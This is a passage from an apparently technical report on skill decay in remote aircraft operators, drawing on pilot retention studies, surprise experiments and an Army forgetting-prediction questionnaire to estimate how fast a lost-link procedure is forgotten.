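The evidence for a rapid early loss is also mixed. The main accuracy line starts at a loss of 0.25, which fits the fast initial forgetting in the memory experiments and the loss among private pilots, which came early and then flattened. Tatel separately analysed a small set of results that the original studies had reported in a different statistical form. For the 39 accuracy results in that set, the line starts at a loss of only 0.07, with a margin of error that includes zero, and falls at nearly the same rate. Tatel suggests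 that relearning during the test may have hidden more of the loss in those studies.

*A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* notes that the exact form of a forgetting curve also depends on how researchers measure performance. When Murre and Dros counted the syllables that Dros could reproduce after reading a row once, the curve was much shallower than his savings curve. Tatel's line is straight only when performance is measured in standard deviations. For the trainees in the earlier example, who need 65 points to pass, the same line implies a pass rate that falls faster over time, by about two percentage points a month between the third and sixth months and about three a month in the second year.

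### What can be said at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months

The table below gives the range across the three curves in the worked example. The losses in standard deviations assume the average accuracy gain of 1.49. The pass rates are for the same trainees as above and start from 93 percent.

| Months without practice | Gain left | Loss in standard deviations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 0.48 | 85% |
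| 6 | 46 to 58% | 0.63 to 0.80 | 76 to 81% |
| 12 | 20 to 49% | 0.76 to 1.18 | 63 to 77% |
| 24 | below zero to 41% | 0.88 to 2.12 | 27 to 73% |

At three months, an average loss of about half a standard deviation is a reasonable estimate for skills with a physical component. The curves agree exactly because of how the example is built, but about half of Tatel's retention intervals fall between one week and six months, so the estimate is based on plenty of data.

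At six months, the average trainee has probably lost about half the gain. The curves differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, far less than tasks differ from one another. For planning refresher training at this interval, how quickly the particular procedure is forgotten matters much more than the shape of the curve.

At 12 months the estimate is much less certain, because so few studies tested retention after more than six months. If the power function that measures time in days is included, the average trainee may have lost 40 to 80 percent of the gain. This range is enough to conclude that a year without practice substantially weakens the average skill, but it is too wide to choose between an annual refresher and one every 18 months.

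No single figure for skill loss is defensible at 24 months. The linear and power curves differ by about 1.2 standard deviations there, so the choice of curve matters about as much as the choice of task. The memory experiments give some reason to expect forgetting to slow down, which would make the linear curve's predicted loss of 2.12 too pessimistic, but their intervals were too short and their material too simple to establish by how much. The longest interval in Tatel's regression is also 24 months. Tatel excluded two longer intervals, of 60 and 120 months, because they were far enough from the rest to distort the slope. The regression therefore has no data for an operator who last practiced a lost-link procedure three years ago.

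## What pilots and other operators forget first

A lost-link response combines several skills, from noticing the failure to sending the command, but the meta-analyses treat each task as a single skill. Research on pilots has examined some of these skills separately and found that they fade at different speeds. Pilots forget the steps of a procedure within months, but they keep the ability to hold a heading, speed and altitude for much longer if they learned it thoroughly. They also seem weak at diagnosing faults, but researchers have mostly tested this without a record of the pilots' earlier skill for comparison.

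All of these tests took place in cockpits, simulators or laboratories. Their results apply best to the parts of a remote operator's work that pilots also do, such as following a drill, checking one display against another and talking to air traffic controllers.

### Private pilots over two years

The most detailed evidence comes from 42 FAA employees, mostly engineers and technicians, who had earned private pilot certificates in an earlier research project. In *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) retested them at those three intervals. Attendance fell from 33 at the first test to 21 at the last. Each time, a flight instructor flew with the pilot in a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft, and tested the same 29 tasks the pilot had performed at certification. The instructor marked each measurement as correct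 or wrong against a fixed tolerance, such as within five knots of the assigned airspeed.

The average error rate rose from 8.9 percent at certification to 38.1 percent at 16 months and 42.4 percent at 24 months. Many of the pilots had taken further training for other FAA projects in the meantime, so Childs and colleagues split them into three groups. The table gives the change in each group's error rate in percentage points, with the number of pilots in brackets.

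| Further training | Certification to 8 months | 8 to 16 months | 16 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 hours on instruments, before the 8-month test | +5.8 (11) | +21.5 (8) | +4.5 (6) |
| Mostly after the 8-month test | +20.3 (15) | +8.9 (12) | +1.3 (11) |
| None | +26.6 (7) | −1.5 (4) | too few pilots |

Pilots without further training lost a great deal of skill in the first eight months and no measurable amount in the next eight, but the first result comes from seven people and the second from four. The pilots may have lost most of their skill within weeks or declined steadily until the eight-month test. Childs and colleagues note that only monthly tests could have shown which happened.

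Childs and colleagues scored 27 of the tasks separately. The next table gives the average percentage of measurements pilots got right, with the largest declines at the top. "On instruments" means the pilot wore a hood that hid the view outside.

| Task | Certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-turns across a road | 88 | 54 | 53 | 41 | −47 |
| Climb at a set rate, on instruments | 84 | 56 | 62 | 38 | −46 |
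| Flight at the lowest controllable speed | 83 | 62 | 37 | 39 | −44 |
| Landing, airport without a tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 | −43 |
| Turns about a point | 83 | 52 | 52 | 41 | −42 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 | −41 |
| Turn by magnetic compass, on instruments | 74 | 51 | 40 | 33 | −41 |
| Landing, airport with a tower | 94 | 68 | 65 | 54 | −40 |
| Short-field take-off | 95 | 75 | 56 | 56 | −39 |
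| Short-field landing | 90 | 67 | 54 | 51 | −39 |
| 180-degree turns, on instruments | 90 | 79 | 63 | 52 | −38 |
| Normal take-off and departure | 95 | 74 | 64 | 60 | −35 |
| Accelerated stall | 90 | 51 | 52 | 57 | −33 |
| Traffic pattern, airport without a tower | 89 | 70 | 52 | 56 | −33 |
| Soft-field take-off | 94 | 80 | 65 | 61 | −33 |
| Recovery from an unusual attitude, on instruments | 97 | 66 | 70 | 66 | −31 |
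| Crosswind landing | 93 | 81 | 58 | 63 | −30 |
| Navigation by radio beacon | 79 | 68 | 48 | 50 | −29 |
| Take-off and departure stall | 99 | 77 | 79 | 71 | −28 |
| Communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 | −26 |
| Approach stall | 98 | 84 | 80 | 76 | −22 |
| Go-around (abandoned landing) | 100 | 90 | 85 | 78 | −22 |
| Forced landing | 95 | 74 | 67 | 76 | −19 |
| Crosswind take-off | 93 | 89 | 53 | 75 | −18 |
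| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 | −15 |
| Engine run-up and pre-take-off check | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Straight and level flight | 72 | 74 | 76 | 66 | −6 |

These averages include pilots with and without further training, and fewer pilots took each successive test, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, the score for engine failure rose by 10 points between the last two tests, although most of the pilots had stopped flying by then.

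Performance on the two emergency tasks, engine failure and forced landing, declined by only about half the average, but a pilot can get three quarters of the measurements right and still omit the action on which the outcome depends. At 24 months, 52 percent of pilots failed to turn on the carburettor heat after the simulated engine failure. Carburettor heat melts ice that may have caused the failure, so it is one of the few actions that might restore engine power. In the forced landing, 26 percent chose a poor landing area and 26 percent could not state the correct procedure.

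### Hand control

The most consistent evidence that skills last is for tracking, the continuous small corrections that keep an aircraft on its intended path. In *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, gave one twice as much practice as the other, and retested both after four months. Some measures of control had declined by a statistically significant amount, but none by enough to matter in operation. A review by MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organization, describes a 1962 experiment in which Fleishman and Parker tested people on a complex tracking task at intervals of up to 24 months. They retained the skill extremely well, and their performance declined only after the 14th month.

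Airline pilots show something similar after years of letting automation fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with the autopilot on and off. Most sometimes practiced with the autopilot off, but only two ever practiced with the flight director off too. The flight director is the display that tells a pilot which way to steer. During arrival and approach, the pilots did not make significantly more errors in course, speed or altitude by hand than with the autopilot. The main exception was the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots strayed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

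The private pilots do not fit this pattern. Several of their largest losses were in precise handling, such as steep turns and turns about a point. The most likely explanation is that they had not learned to fly as well as the airline pilots. They had about 73 hours of flying at certification, far fewer than the airline pilots had. Fleishman and Parker also concluded that retention depended on initial proficiency. Childs and colleagues offer a second explanation, that pilots still knew how to move the controls but had lost the sense of what should be happening at each moment, so they corrected too late.

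Novices lose tracking skill even when a task requires little else. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 people with no experience to keep a simulated airliner level in roll and pitch, using 100 runs of 90 seconds each, or two and a half hours in all. Retests between two and six months later suggested that the skill declined quickly at first and then more slowly, and that people regained it faster than they had first learned it.

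Experienced pilots can lose skill too. In the experiment reported in *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand from basic instrument readings. The paper attributes an erosion of fine-motor flying skill to flight-deck automation. This need not contradict the 747 results, since pilots can lose precision and still stay within the 10 knots and 300 feet that Casner and colleagues allowed.

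Skill at flying by hand appears to last longest, but operators of small delivery drones hardly need it. It matters more for operators who steer large uncrewed aircraft with a stick.

### Recall of steps

The 1971 simulator experiment also gives the clearest contrast between components of skill, because it measured aircraft control and procedures in the same people over the same four months. Both groups still remembered more or less how to fly, but their performance of procedures, sequences of separate actions in a set order, deteriorated by an amount that Mengelkoch and colleagues judged practically important. A general loss of familiarity with the simulator therefore cannot explain the result. Arthur and colleagues similarly found that cognitive tasks show greater loss than physical ones. Casner and colleagues conclude from the 1971 experiment that people need to practice procedures often,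 however well they learned them at first.

Childs and colleagues reviewed the 24-month results to find errors that were mainly mental or procedural.

| Error at 24 months | Share of pilots |
|---|---|
| Failed to understand or comply with at least one message from air traffic control | 100% |
| Failed to tune the correct radio frequency | 91% |
| Did not identify the navigation beacon before using it | 83% |
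| Could not state whom to contact, and how, to change the flight plan | 83% |
| Entered one or more stall exercises incorrectly | 70% |
| Skipped the cockpit check before landing at an airport without a tower | 65% |
| Left the carburettor heat off after an engine failure | 52% |

Childs and colleagues chose the items on this list after seeing the results, and they do not give the share of pilots who made each error at certification. Later performance can be compared with certification for communications, because pilots had scored 100 percent on that task two years earlier. Some of the pilots who made the other errors may never have learned those steps reliably.

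Errors are also hard to assign to one component. A pilot who climbs past the level-off altitude may have remembered the altitude but handled the aircraft badly, forgotten the altitude, or forgotten to stop the climb in time. The instructor marks the same error in each case. Childs and colleagues thought the last explanation was the most common and suspected that forgotten requirements caused most of the decline in the study, but their measurements cannot confirm that.

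The airline pilots made errors of the same kind. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight management computer, which normally steers the aircraft from point to point, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this method thoroughly but no longer practiced it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one pilot finished the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

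That last error matters for remote operators because pilots who knew a step did not always carry it out. They had trouble keeping track of where they were in the sequence and what came next. An operator responding to a lost link also has to keep track of the sequence, remembering to call air traffic control while watching the aircraft turn for home.

One task in Childs's study shows how much of the problem is remembering what to do. The engine run-up and pre-take-off check was the only task for which pilots used a written checklist, and the only one whose decline over two years was not statistically significant. Every pilot remembered to consult the list at certification and again at 16 months, when their scores were still perfect. But they did so in a stationary aircraft, with nothing going wrong.

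### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is the hardest component to study because researchers have to create a fault without announcing it. Casner and colleagues disabled the 747 simulator's warning system and introduced three instrument failures: a lagging altimeter, a heading indicator that pointed the wrong way, and a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong.

Noticing the fault was not the problem. In 47 of the 48 cases the pilot said something to show that a reading looked wrong. What happened next varied much more:

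- Altimeter. Eleven of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters, and 13 identified the fault. All five who made no comparison strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, and so did seven who made one.
- Heading indicator. Ten pilots checked another indicator, nine identified the fault, and six followed the faulty instrument off course.
- Airspeed. Fifteen pilots eventually identified the fault, but 15 also slowed until the stall warning went off. For half of the pilots it went off at least four times, and for one it went off 13 times.

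The first two cases resemble a frozen ground-station display because the pilot only had to look at an available independent reading. A remote operator whose workstation freezes can look at the tablet, but these results suggest that a substantial minority of operators might not, even after noticing that something is wrong. The rate of noticing probably transfers less well, since the pilots were flying by the faulty instruments, whereas an operator may be looking at another aircraft.

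None of this shows how fast the skill fades, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier score to compare and no defined period without practice. Pilots who had seen puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the others, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures. So some of the weakness may come from their original training rather than from forgetting.

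Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30 percent over four months, and uses this figure to set an exponential forgetting curve. Their paper reports no such decline. The four months come from the 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarize. Leonidov also assumes that pilots need to keep 80 percent of their original skill, a threshold the curve reaches after about two and a half months. No measurement supports a refresher interval calculated this way.

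*Cognitive Skill Degradation* reports a later FAA experiment on how cognitive skill relates to time away from flying. Twenty-four airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 each completed seven simulated scenarios. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates from it, which make up most of a diagnosis, appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest did the first three slightly less often than the other pilots. Factual knowledge of how the automatic flight systems work and interact also appeared to fade more than other knowledge.

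According to the report, the losses were not due solely to time away. Each group had eight pilots, none of whom had been tested earlier, so differences in ability or experience could easily hide the effects of a year of forgetting or be mistaken for them. The results support the view that diagnostic skill is fragile, but they can't be used to estimate a monthly rate of loss.

People who never stop working may also lose skills they don't use. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation is doing, and lose them when they stop paying attention. The correlations fit that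 explanation, but they would also appear if some pilots were less attentive in the simulator that day. If Casner and colleagues are right, months of quiet supervision would preserve a remote operator's diagnostic skill only if supervising involves some diagnosis.

### Skills that normal work keeps in use

Practicing some flying tasks can help pilots retain their skill at others. At the eight-month test, private pilots who had just taken instrument training made fewer errors than the group due to take it later. They did better on all nine tasks that the course had left out, including engine failure and forced landing, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The benefit did not last, as the same group's error rate rose by 21.5 points over the next eight months. The FAA had assigned the pilots to training for its own purposes, so the groups may have differed in other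 ways.

That result is encouraging for people who keep flying, but it came from 40 hours of active instruction, and other evidence suggests that routine flying mainly preserves the skills it uses. Childs and colleagues cite a study by Hollister and colleagues in which private and commercial pilots scored highest on the skills they used most in ordinary flights and lowest on those they seldom practiced, such as stalls. They also cite a US National Transportation Safety Board study of accidents after an engine failure on light twin-engine aircraft. Many of the pilots had more than 3,000 flying hours, and the Board thought that a lack of recurrent practice might have contributed more to the accidents than poor initial training did.

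*Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011) tested how well F-16 pilots kept skills that their normal work includes. Holt and colleagues gave the pilots five days of simulated air combat and retested them after three or six months of ordinary duty. They measured what they call residual skill decay, the loss that remains after whatever practice the job has provided. The 72 pilots with complete results, in 18 teams of four, showed no significant change in any measure of mission outcome, such as how many attacking aircraft the teams stopped.

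Some of the detailed measures even improved over the break. Teams that returned after three months spent about 42 percent more time too close to enemy aircraft to break off safely, but teams that returned after six months had improved by 52 percent on the same measure. The two groups had probably done different amounts of relevant flying in between. Holt and colleagues tried to find out with an online survey, but too few pilots answered.

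Holt and colleagues still strongly suspect that some decay occurred. They attribute their failure to detect it to the small sample, the pilots' experience, the practice they got on duty, and scores so high after training that later differences were hard to detect. They were worried about pilots on long, uneventful patrols, who get few chances to use their training. Those pilots would resemble remote operators much more closely than the pilots they tested, who followed normal training routines throughout.

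### The likely order for a lost link

This evidence suggests that operators would forget the steps of a lost-link response in a rough order. They would probably first lose the arbitrary details, such as the 15-second limit, the sequence of calls and the settings on the backup station. Pilots forgot details of this kind within four to eight months. Checks that confirm a problem or a result would also be at risk early, because operators can easily skip them without any immediate consequence. The ability to recognize that a display looks wrong should last longer, at least in someone who watches it every day, and the physical skill of sending a command hardly fades at all.

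It is less clear how quickly communication skills fade. Among private pilots who had mostly stopped flying, the communication error rate rose from zero to 26 percent. But in the FAA's simulator study, communication was among the more durable skills of airline pilots, who talk to controllers on every flight. Remote operators who routinely talk to controllers might also keep the skill, but those who do so only in an emergency would be in the private pilots' position.

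### Whether pilots know what they have lost

An operator who knew which steps they had forgotten could ask for help with those. Childs and colleagues tested whether pilots could judge this by having them rate their own proficiency on every task before and after the flight at the eight-month check. Ratings of flying as a whole correlated reasonably well with actual performance, at 0.50 before the flight and 0.69 after it. For individual tasks, the correlation averaged 0.36 and ranged from −0.10 to 0.69. Childs and colleagues call the ability to judge specific tasks negligible, which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.36, but the task ratings accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in performance.

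Pilots who have not flown for months have an obvious reason to think they are rusty. Remote operators who work every day do not, and may feel current in everything because they are current in supervision. Airline pilots provide some evidence of this. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 of them flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate on every manoeuvre. The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, but they had presumably once met the standard, since airline pilots need that certificate.

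A written test would not fill the gap. The private pilots' average score on a 60-question multiple-choice test fell from 91.5 percent at certification to 82.2 percent eight months later, a much smaller loss than in the air. The correlation between written score and error rate in flight was −0.29, which was not statistically significant, but the sample of about 33 pilots was too small to rule out a moderately strong relationship. Still, the questions covered general theory, and a pilot could answer them well but forget to turn on the carburettor heat. Similarly, a remote operator could explain what a lost link is but forget whom to call.

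## Why a scheduled test overstates readiness for an unannounced emergency

A simulator check is closer to the real job than a written test, but it still overstates operators' readiness. The operator nearly always knows that an emergency is coming and often gets several attempts, whereas a link failure during an ordinary shift comes without warning and only the first attempt counts.

### Relearning during the test

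Relearning makes the loss after a break hard to measure, because the result depends on when during retraining the researcher takes the score. Tatel describes early experiments in which researchers used themselves as subjects. One of them, Swift, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Subjects in such studies usually could not match their old performance at first, but they recovered it in less time than they had taken to learn it.

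Many retention studies average several attempts, which combines the skill trainees lost with the skill they regained during the test. Suppose trainees who averaged 80 points at the end of training return six months later and make five attempts at the lost-link drill, with average scores of 60, 70, 76, 79 and 80. The mean of the five is 73, a loss of 7 points, but the loss on the first attempt was 20 points. With a standard deviation of 10, a researcher could report an effect size (d) of −0.7 or −2.0 from the same session. If the pass mark is 65, about 79 percent of trainees would pass based on the five-attempt mean, but only 31 percent based on the first attempt.

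In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel tested 150 people on two air traffic control tasks, one more realistic than the other, and two versions of a task that required searching a display and memory. After a month's break, the apparent loss of skill depended on how they measured and analysed performance, and relearning was a particular source of bias. The air traffic control tasks resemble remote supervision more closely than most tasks in the meta-analyses do. But a month is a short interval for an emergency drill, and the bias may grow after a longer one, when people have more to relearn.

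The average loss of 0.08 standard deviations per month is probably too low for a first attempt, because some of the pooled studies did not measure that attempt separately. The underestimate may be smaller for remote operators, since some of the trouble on a first attempt comes from unfamiliar equipment and they use most of theirs every day.

### Trading speed for accuracy

When people who are out of practice slow down to avoid mistakes (the speed-accuracy trade-off), their accuracy scores can improve even as their skill declines.

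For example, an examiner might score the lost-link drill on a ten-item checklist. At the end of training, an operator finishes in 40 seconds with two errors. Six months later, the operator takes 70 seconds and makes one error. Accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the operator is now little more than halfway through at 40 seconds. Tatel notes that such a result makes it hard to tell whether a person's skill has changed or only how they balance speed and accuracy. The examiner could find out by giving the operator 40 seconds again and counting the correct steps.

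Instructions can affect whether an operator favors speed or accuracy, so an examiner who stresses correct procedure may get slow, careful runs. These are a poor guide to how the operator would perform when the aircraft's battery is running out.

The problem can begin in training. Speed keeps improving with practice, but accuracy often levels off early, so training that ends after two faultless runs could leave the operator still slow.

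### The same emergency with and without warning

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots handled a stall, wind shear and an engine failure in a simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practiced. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven said this was because ordinary drills never teach people to recognize an emergency in the many forms it can take.

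The unfamiliar emergencies differed from the drills in more than timing, so the pilots' errors could have come from surprise or the new circumstances. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also point out that Casner, Geven and Williams did not report whether the pilots were surprised. Landman and colleagues isolated surprise more carefully by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice.

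The pilots first practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they succeeded, which took two or three attempts on average. For the announced stall, the experimenters said that the aircraft would stall as it crossed a landmark. For the unannounced one, they told the pilots that a new part of the session on spatial illusions had begun. They then asked the pilots to rate their sickness on a scale placed low in the cockpit, so that they were looking away from the instruments when the stall began. Half the pilots had the announced stall first and half had the unannounced one first, to control for order effects.

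| Recovery step | Announced stall | Unannounced stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down soon and firmly enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of these criteria in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, and 14 met fewer. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the pilots had practiced the recovery earlier in the same session. The differences range from 0.61 to 1.23 standard deviations. Tatel's line for accuracy reaches losses of that size after about five months to a year without practice. The comparison is loose, since Landman and colleagues converted their figures from pass-or-fail criteria, but it suggests that the lack of a warning can reduce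 performance as much as months of skill decay.

The effect on the flight was much smaller. The pilots lost about 1,700 feet in the unannounced stall and 1,500 in the announced one, and none came close to a critical safety limit. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so the brief practice had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might protect pilots against surprise.

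Pilots took 4.1 seconds to react to the unannounced stall and 2.0 seconds to the announced one, but some of the extra delay probably came from looking away for the sickness rating. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of surprise and distraction. That combination is realistic for a remote operator, because anyone supervising many aircraft will usually be looking at a different one when a link fails.

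The same Dutch research group later tested whether practice could prepare pilots for surprise. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs with a failed engine or a failed rudder, about half an hour of flying in all. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and mostly repeated identical runs. The first time the other ten met each problem, they knew only that something would go wrong, and the timing, the wind and often the side of the failure changed between runs. All 20 then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport, where one engine lost most of its power and the rudder later became weak. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft.

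During practice, the pilots who knew what was coming had generally named the fault sooner, so an examiner who timed them then would have ranked the groups in the wrong order. The advantage of unpredictable practice did not extend to a drifting airspeed reading, a fault that neither group had practiced and that both handled about equally well. The tests came right after practice, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

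### The first minute of an unannounced lost link

A scheduled check makes most of the six steps in the lost-link procedure easier. The table compares a check on one aircraft with a failure during a shift in which the operator supervises many.

| Step | Scheduled check | Unannounced failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator watches the display that is about to freeze. | The operator may be watching another aircraft, and position data may keep arriving. |
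| Diagnose | The operator already knows what kind of fault to expect. | The operator must tell a lost link from a weak one, and a faulty aircraft from a faulty ground station. |
| Decide | The operator applies the rule they came to demonstrate. | The operator must recall the rule and check this aircraft's battery and the traffic around it. |
| Command | There is only one aircraft to bring home. | The operator must find the right aircraft on the backup station. |
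| Verify | The operator can follow the aircraft until it has turned. | Other aircraft may need attention before the turn is complete. |
| Tell air traffic control | The examiner is waiting for the call. | The operator must remember to make the call. |

A high supervision ratio is likely to slow noticing more than any other part of the response. Langley's 15-second limit starts when the link fails. Suppose an operator checks 20 aircraft in turn for three seconds each, so that a full round takes a minute. The operator would get to the failed aircraft after 30 seconds on average, and would miss the 15-second limit in three cases out of four. With five aircraft, a round takes 15 seconds and the operator would always look in time, though sometimes only just. A good alarm would remove most of this delay, but the operator would still have to stop thinking about another aircraft and work out what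 the alarm meant.

Landman and colleagues explain surprise in similar terms. People interpret what they see through a mental frame of related knowledge and expectations, and after a surprising event they must replace that frame before they can retrieve the right procedure. One of their pilots said he had a different mental image of the coming task and had to switch. In a scheduled check, the operator has already made that switch before the check begins.

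Advance notice also shortens the retention interval. An operator who knows the date of a check can reread the procedure the night before. The check then measures what the operator remembers after a day, even if they last practiced the procedure six months ago.

### Whether surprise matters as much at a desk

Surprise probably does less harm to remote operators than to pilots in a stalling aircraft. Stalls happen fast, and the pilot feels the aircraft move and may be in danger. A remote operator sits in a quiet room and may have a checklist within reach. A drone that loses its link follows its programmed route home, so a few seconds of confusion may not matter.

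Part of the answer depends on the difference between surprise and startle. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, while surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations. Surprise can occur without startle when an event develops slowly and poses no immediate threat. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes simulator scenarios that used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to surprise pilots and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. Losing the link to an aircraft is rare and may be puzzling, so it could surprise an operator at a desk without startling them.

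In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots rated their surprise on a scale from 0 to 10, averaging 1.4 in the announced stall and 8.4 in the unannounced one. Startle, rated on the same scale, rose from 1.2 to 4.3, but anxiety did not differ significantly, and heart rate climbed by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls. This suggests that people can miss steps without being more afraid, although surprise may not be the whole explanation, since startle also rose. But in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan*, the heart rates of pilots with between 15 and 2,050 flight hours rose more when a simulated engine failed without warning. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, researchers still need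 to establish how intense or threatening an event must be to cause startle.

Extra time does not always help. In the Dutch training experiment, the engine lost power over 20 seconds and the pilots had the rest of the circuit to plan a landing, but eight of the ten whose practice had been predictable still failed to reach the runway. The task included difficult manual flying, which most remote operators never do, so the result is better evidence about understanding an unfamiliar fault than about how often an operator would fail.

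Working at a desk may also make operators more likely to be surprised. Martin, an expert quoted by New Zealand's aviation regulator (CAA New Zealand, 2017), argues that critical events surprise pilots more than they did some decades ago, when things routinely went wrong, because pilots now expect them so little. Remote operators of highly reliable aircraft would presumably expect them even less.

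The objection is therefore strongest for slow contingencies that the aircraft can handle on its own, such as a lost link with a clear route home and plenty of battery, and weakest for a traffic conflict, where the operator must order a descent at once. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* similarly argues that researchers need to distinguish unexpected events by urgency to understand how pilots respond.

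The combined effect of a long retention interval and surprise is unknown. Landman and colleagues surprised pilots who had just practiced, while retention studies usually test people who know that a test is coming. Surprise may make a faded procedure even harder to retrieve, so that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Researchers could test this by dividing the 60 novices in the earlier example into four groups of 15. Two groups would face a lost link the day after training and two after six months, with one group at each interval warned beforehand. The unwarned group's first attempt at six months would most closely resemble an operator's situation in a real emergency.

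## Predicting how fast one particular procedure will be forgotten

People forget some tasks much faster than others, so a training manager cannot use an average curve to predict how fast operators will forget the lost-link drill. Researchers have tried to predict forgetting from the features of the task, each trainee's scores, and the way air traffic controllers watch their screens. Nobody appears to have applied any of these methods to remote operators, but the oldest is simple enough to work through by hand.

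### The Army's questionnaire

The US Army could not test large numbers of soldiers on every task it taught, so its research institute commissioned a method that predicts forgetting from a description of the task. The method, called the User's Decision Aid, consists of ten questions. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total means slower forgetting. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) defines what each answer means. The table applies these definitions to the six-step lost-link procedure, for an operator working from memory and for one with a checklist on the screen.

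| Question | Points for each answer | From memory | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the task use a job or memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | skipped | 25 |
| 3. How many steps? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4. Must the steps follow a definite order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 | 0 | 0 |
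| 5. Does the task show whether you are doing it correctly? | For all steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 6. Is there a time limit? | No 40, easy to meet 35, difficult to meet 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8. How many facts must you memorize? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more 0 | 13 | 18 |
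| 9. How hard are they to remember? | Nothing to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 | 31 |
| 10. How much motor skill? | None 2, small 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 88 | 138 |

Most of these answers involve some judgement. Only some steps have a fixed order, because the operator has to decide before sending the return command but can call air traffic control before or after checking the turn. The aircraft's turn for home confirms the return command, but nothing on the screen shows that the operator forgot a call, so only a few steps provide their own feedback. The thinking counts as complex because the manual classes choices that way when they depend on subtle but discrete clues, such as telling one type of aircraft from another.

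The checklist meets the manual's definition of "very good" because the user needs only a little more information. It can list the steps and explain how to do each one, but the operator still has to notice the frozen display and work out whether one link has failed or both. The checklist adds 50 points, 24 of them because the operator has fewer and easier facts to memorize.

Rose and colleagues convert the total into the share of people who can still perform the task correctly:

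share able = 100 × ((score − 80) / 100)^(weeks / 8)

The curve is exponential, so for a procedure with a score of 140, the percentage of people able to perform it falls to 60 after 8 weeks and 36 after 16. The next table shows this percentage for several scores.

| Score | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (lost link from memory) | 28 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
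| 120 | 63 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 138 (lost link with a very good checklist) | 76 | 58 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| 151 (lost link with an excellent checklist) | 84 | 71 | 50 | 33 | 11 |
| 170 | 95 | 90 | 81 | 71 | 50 |

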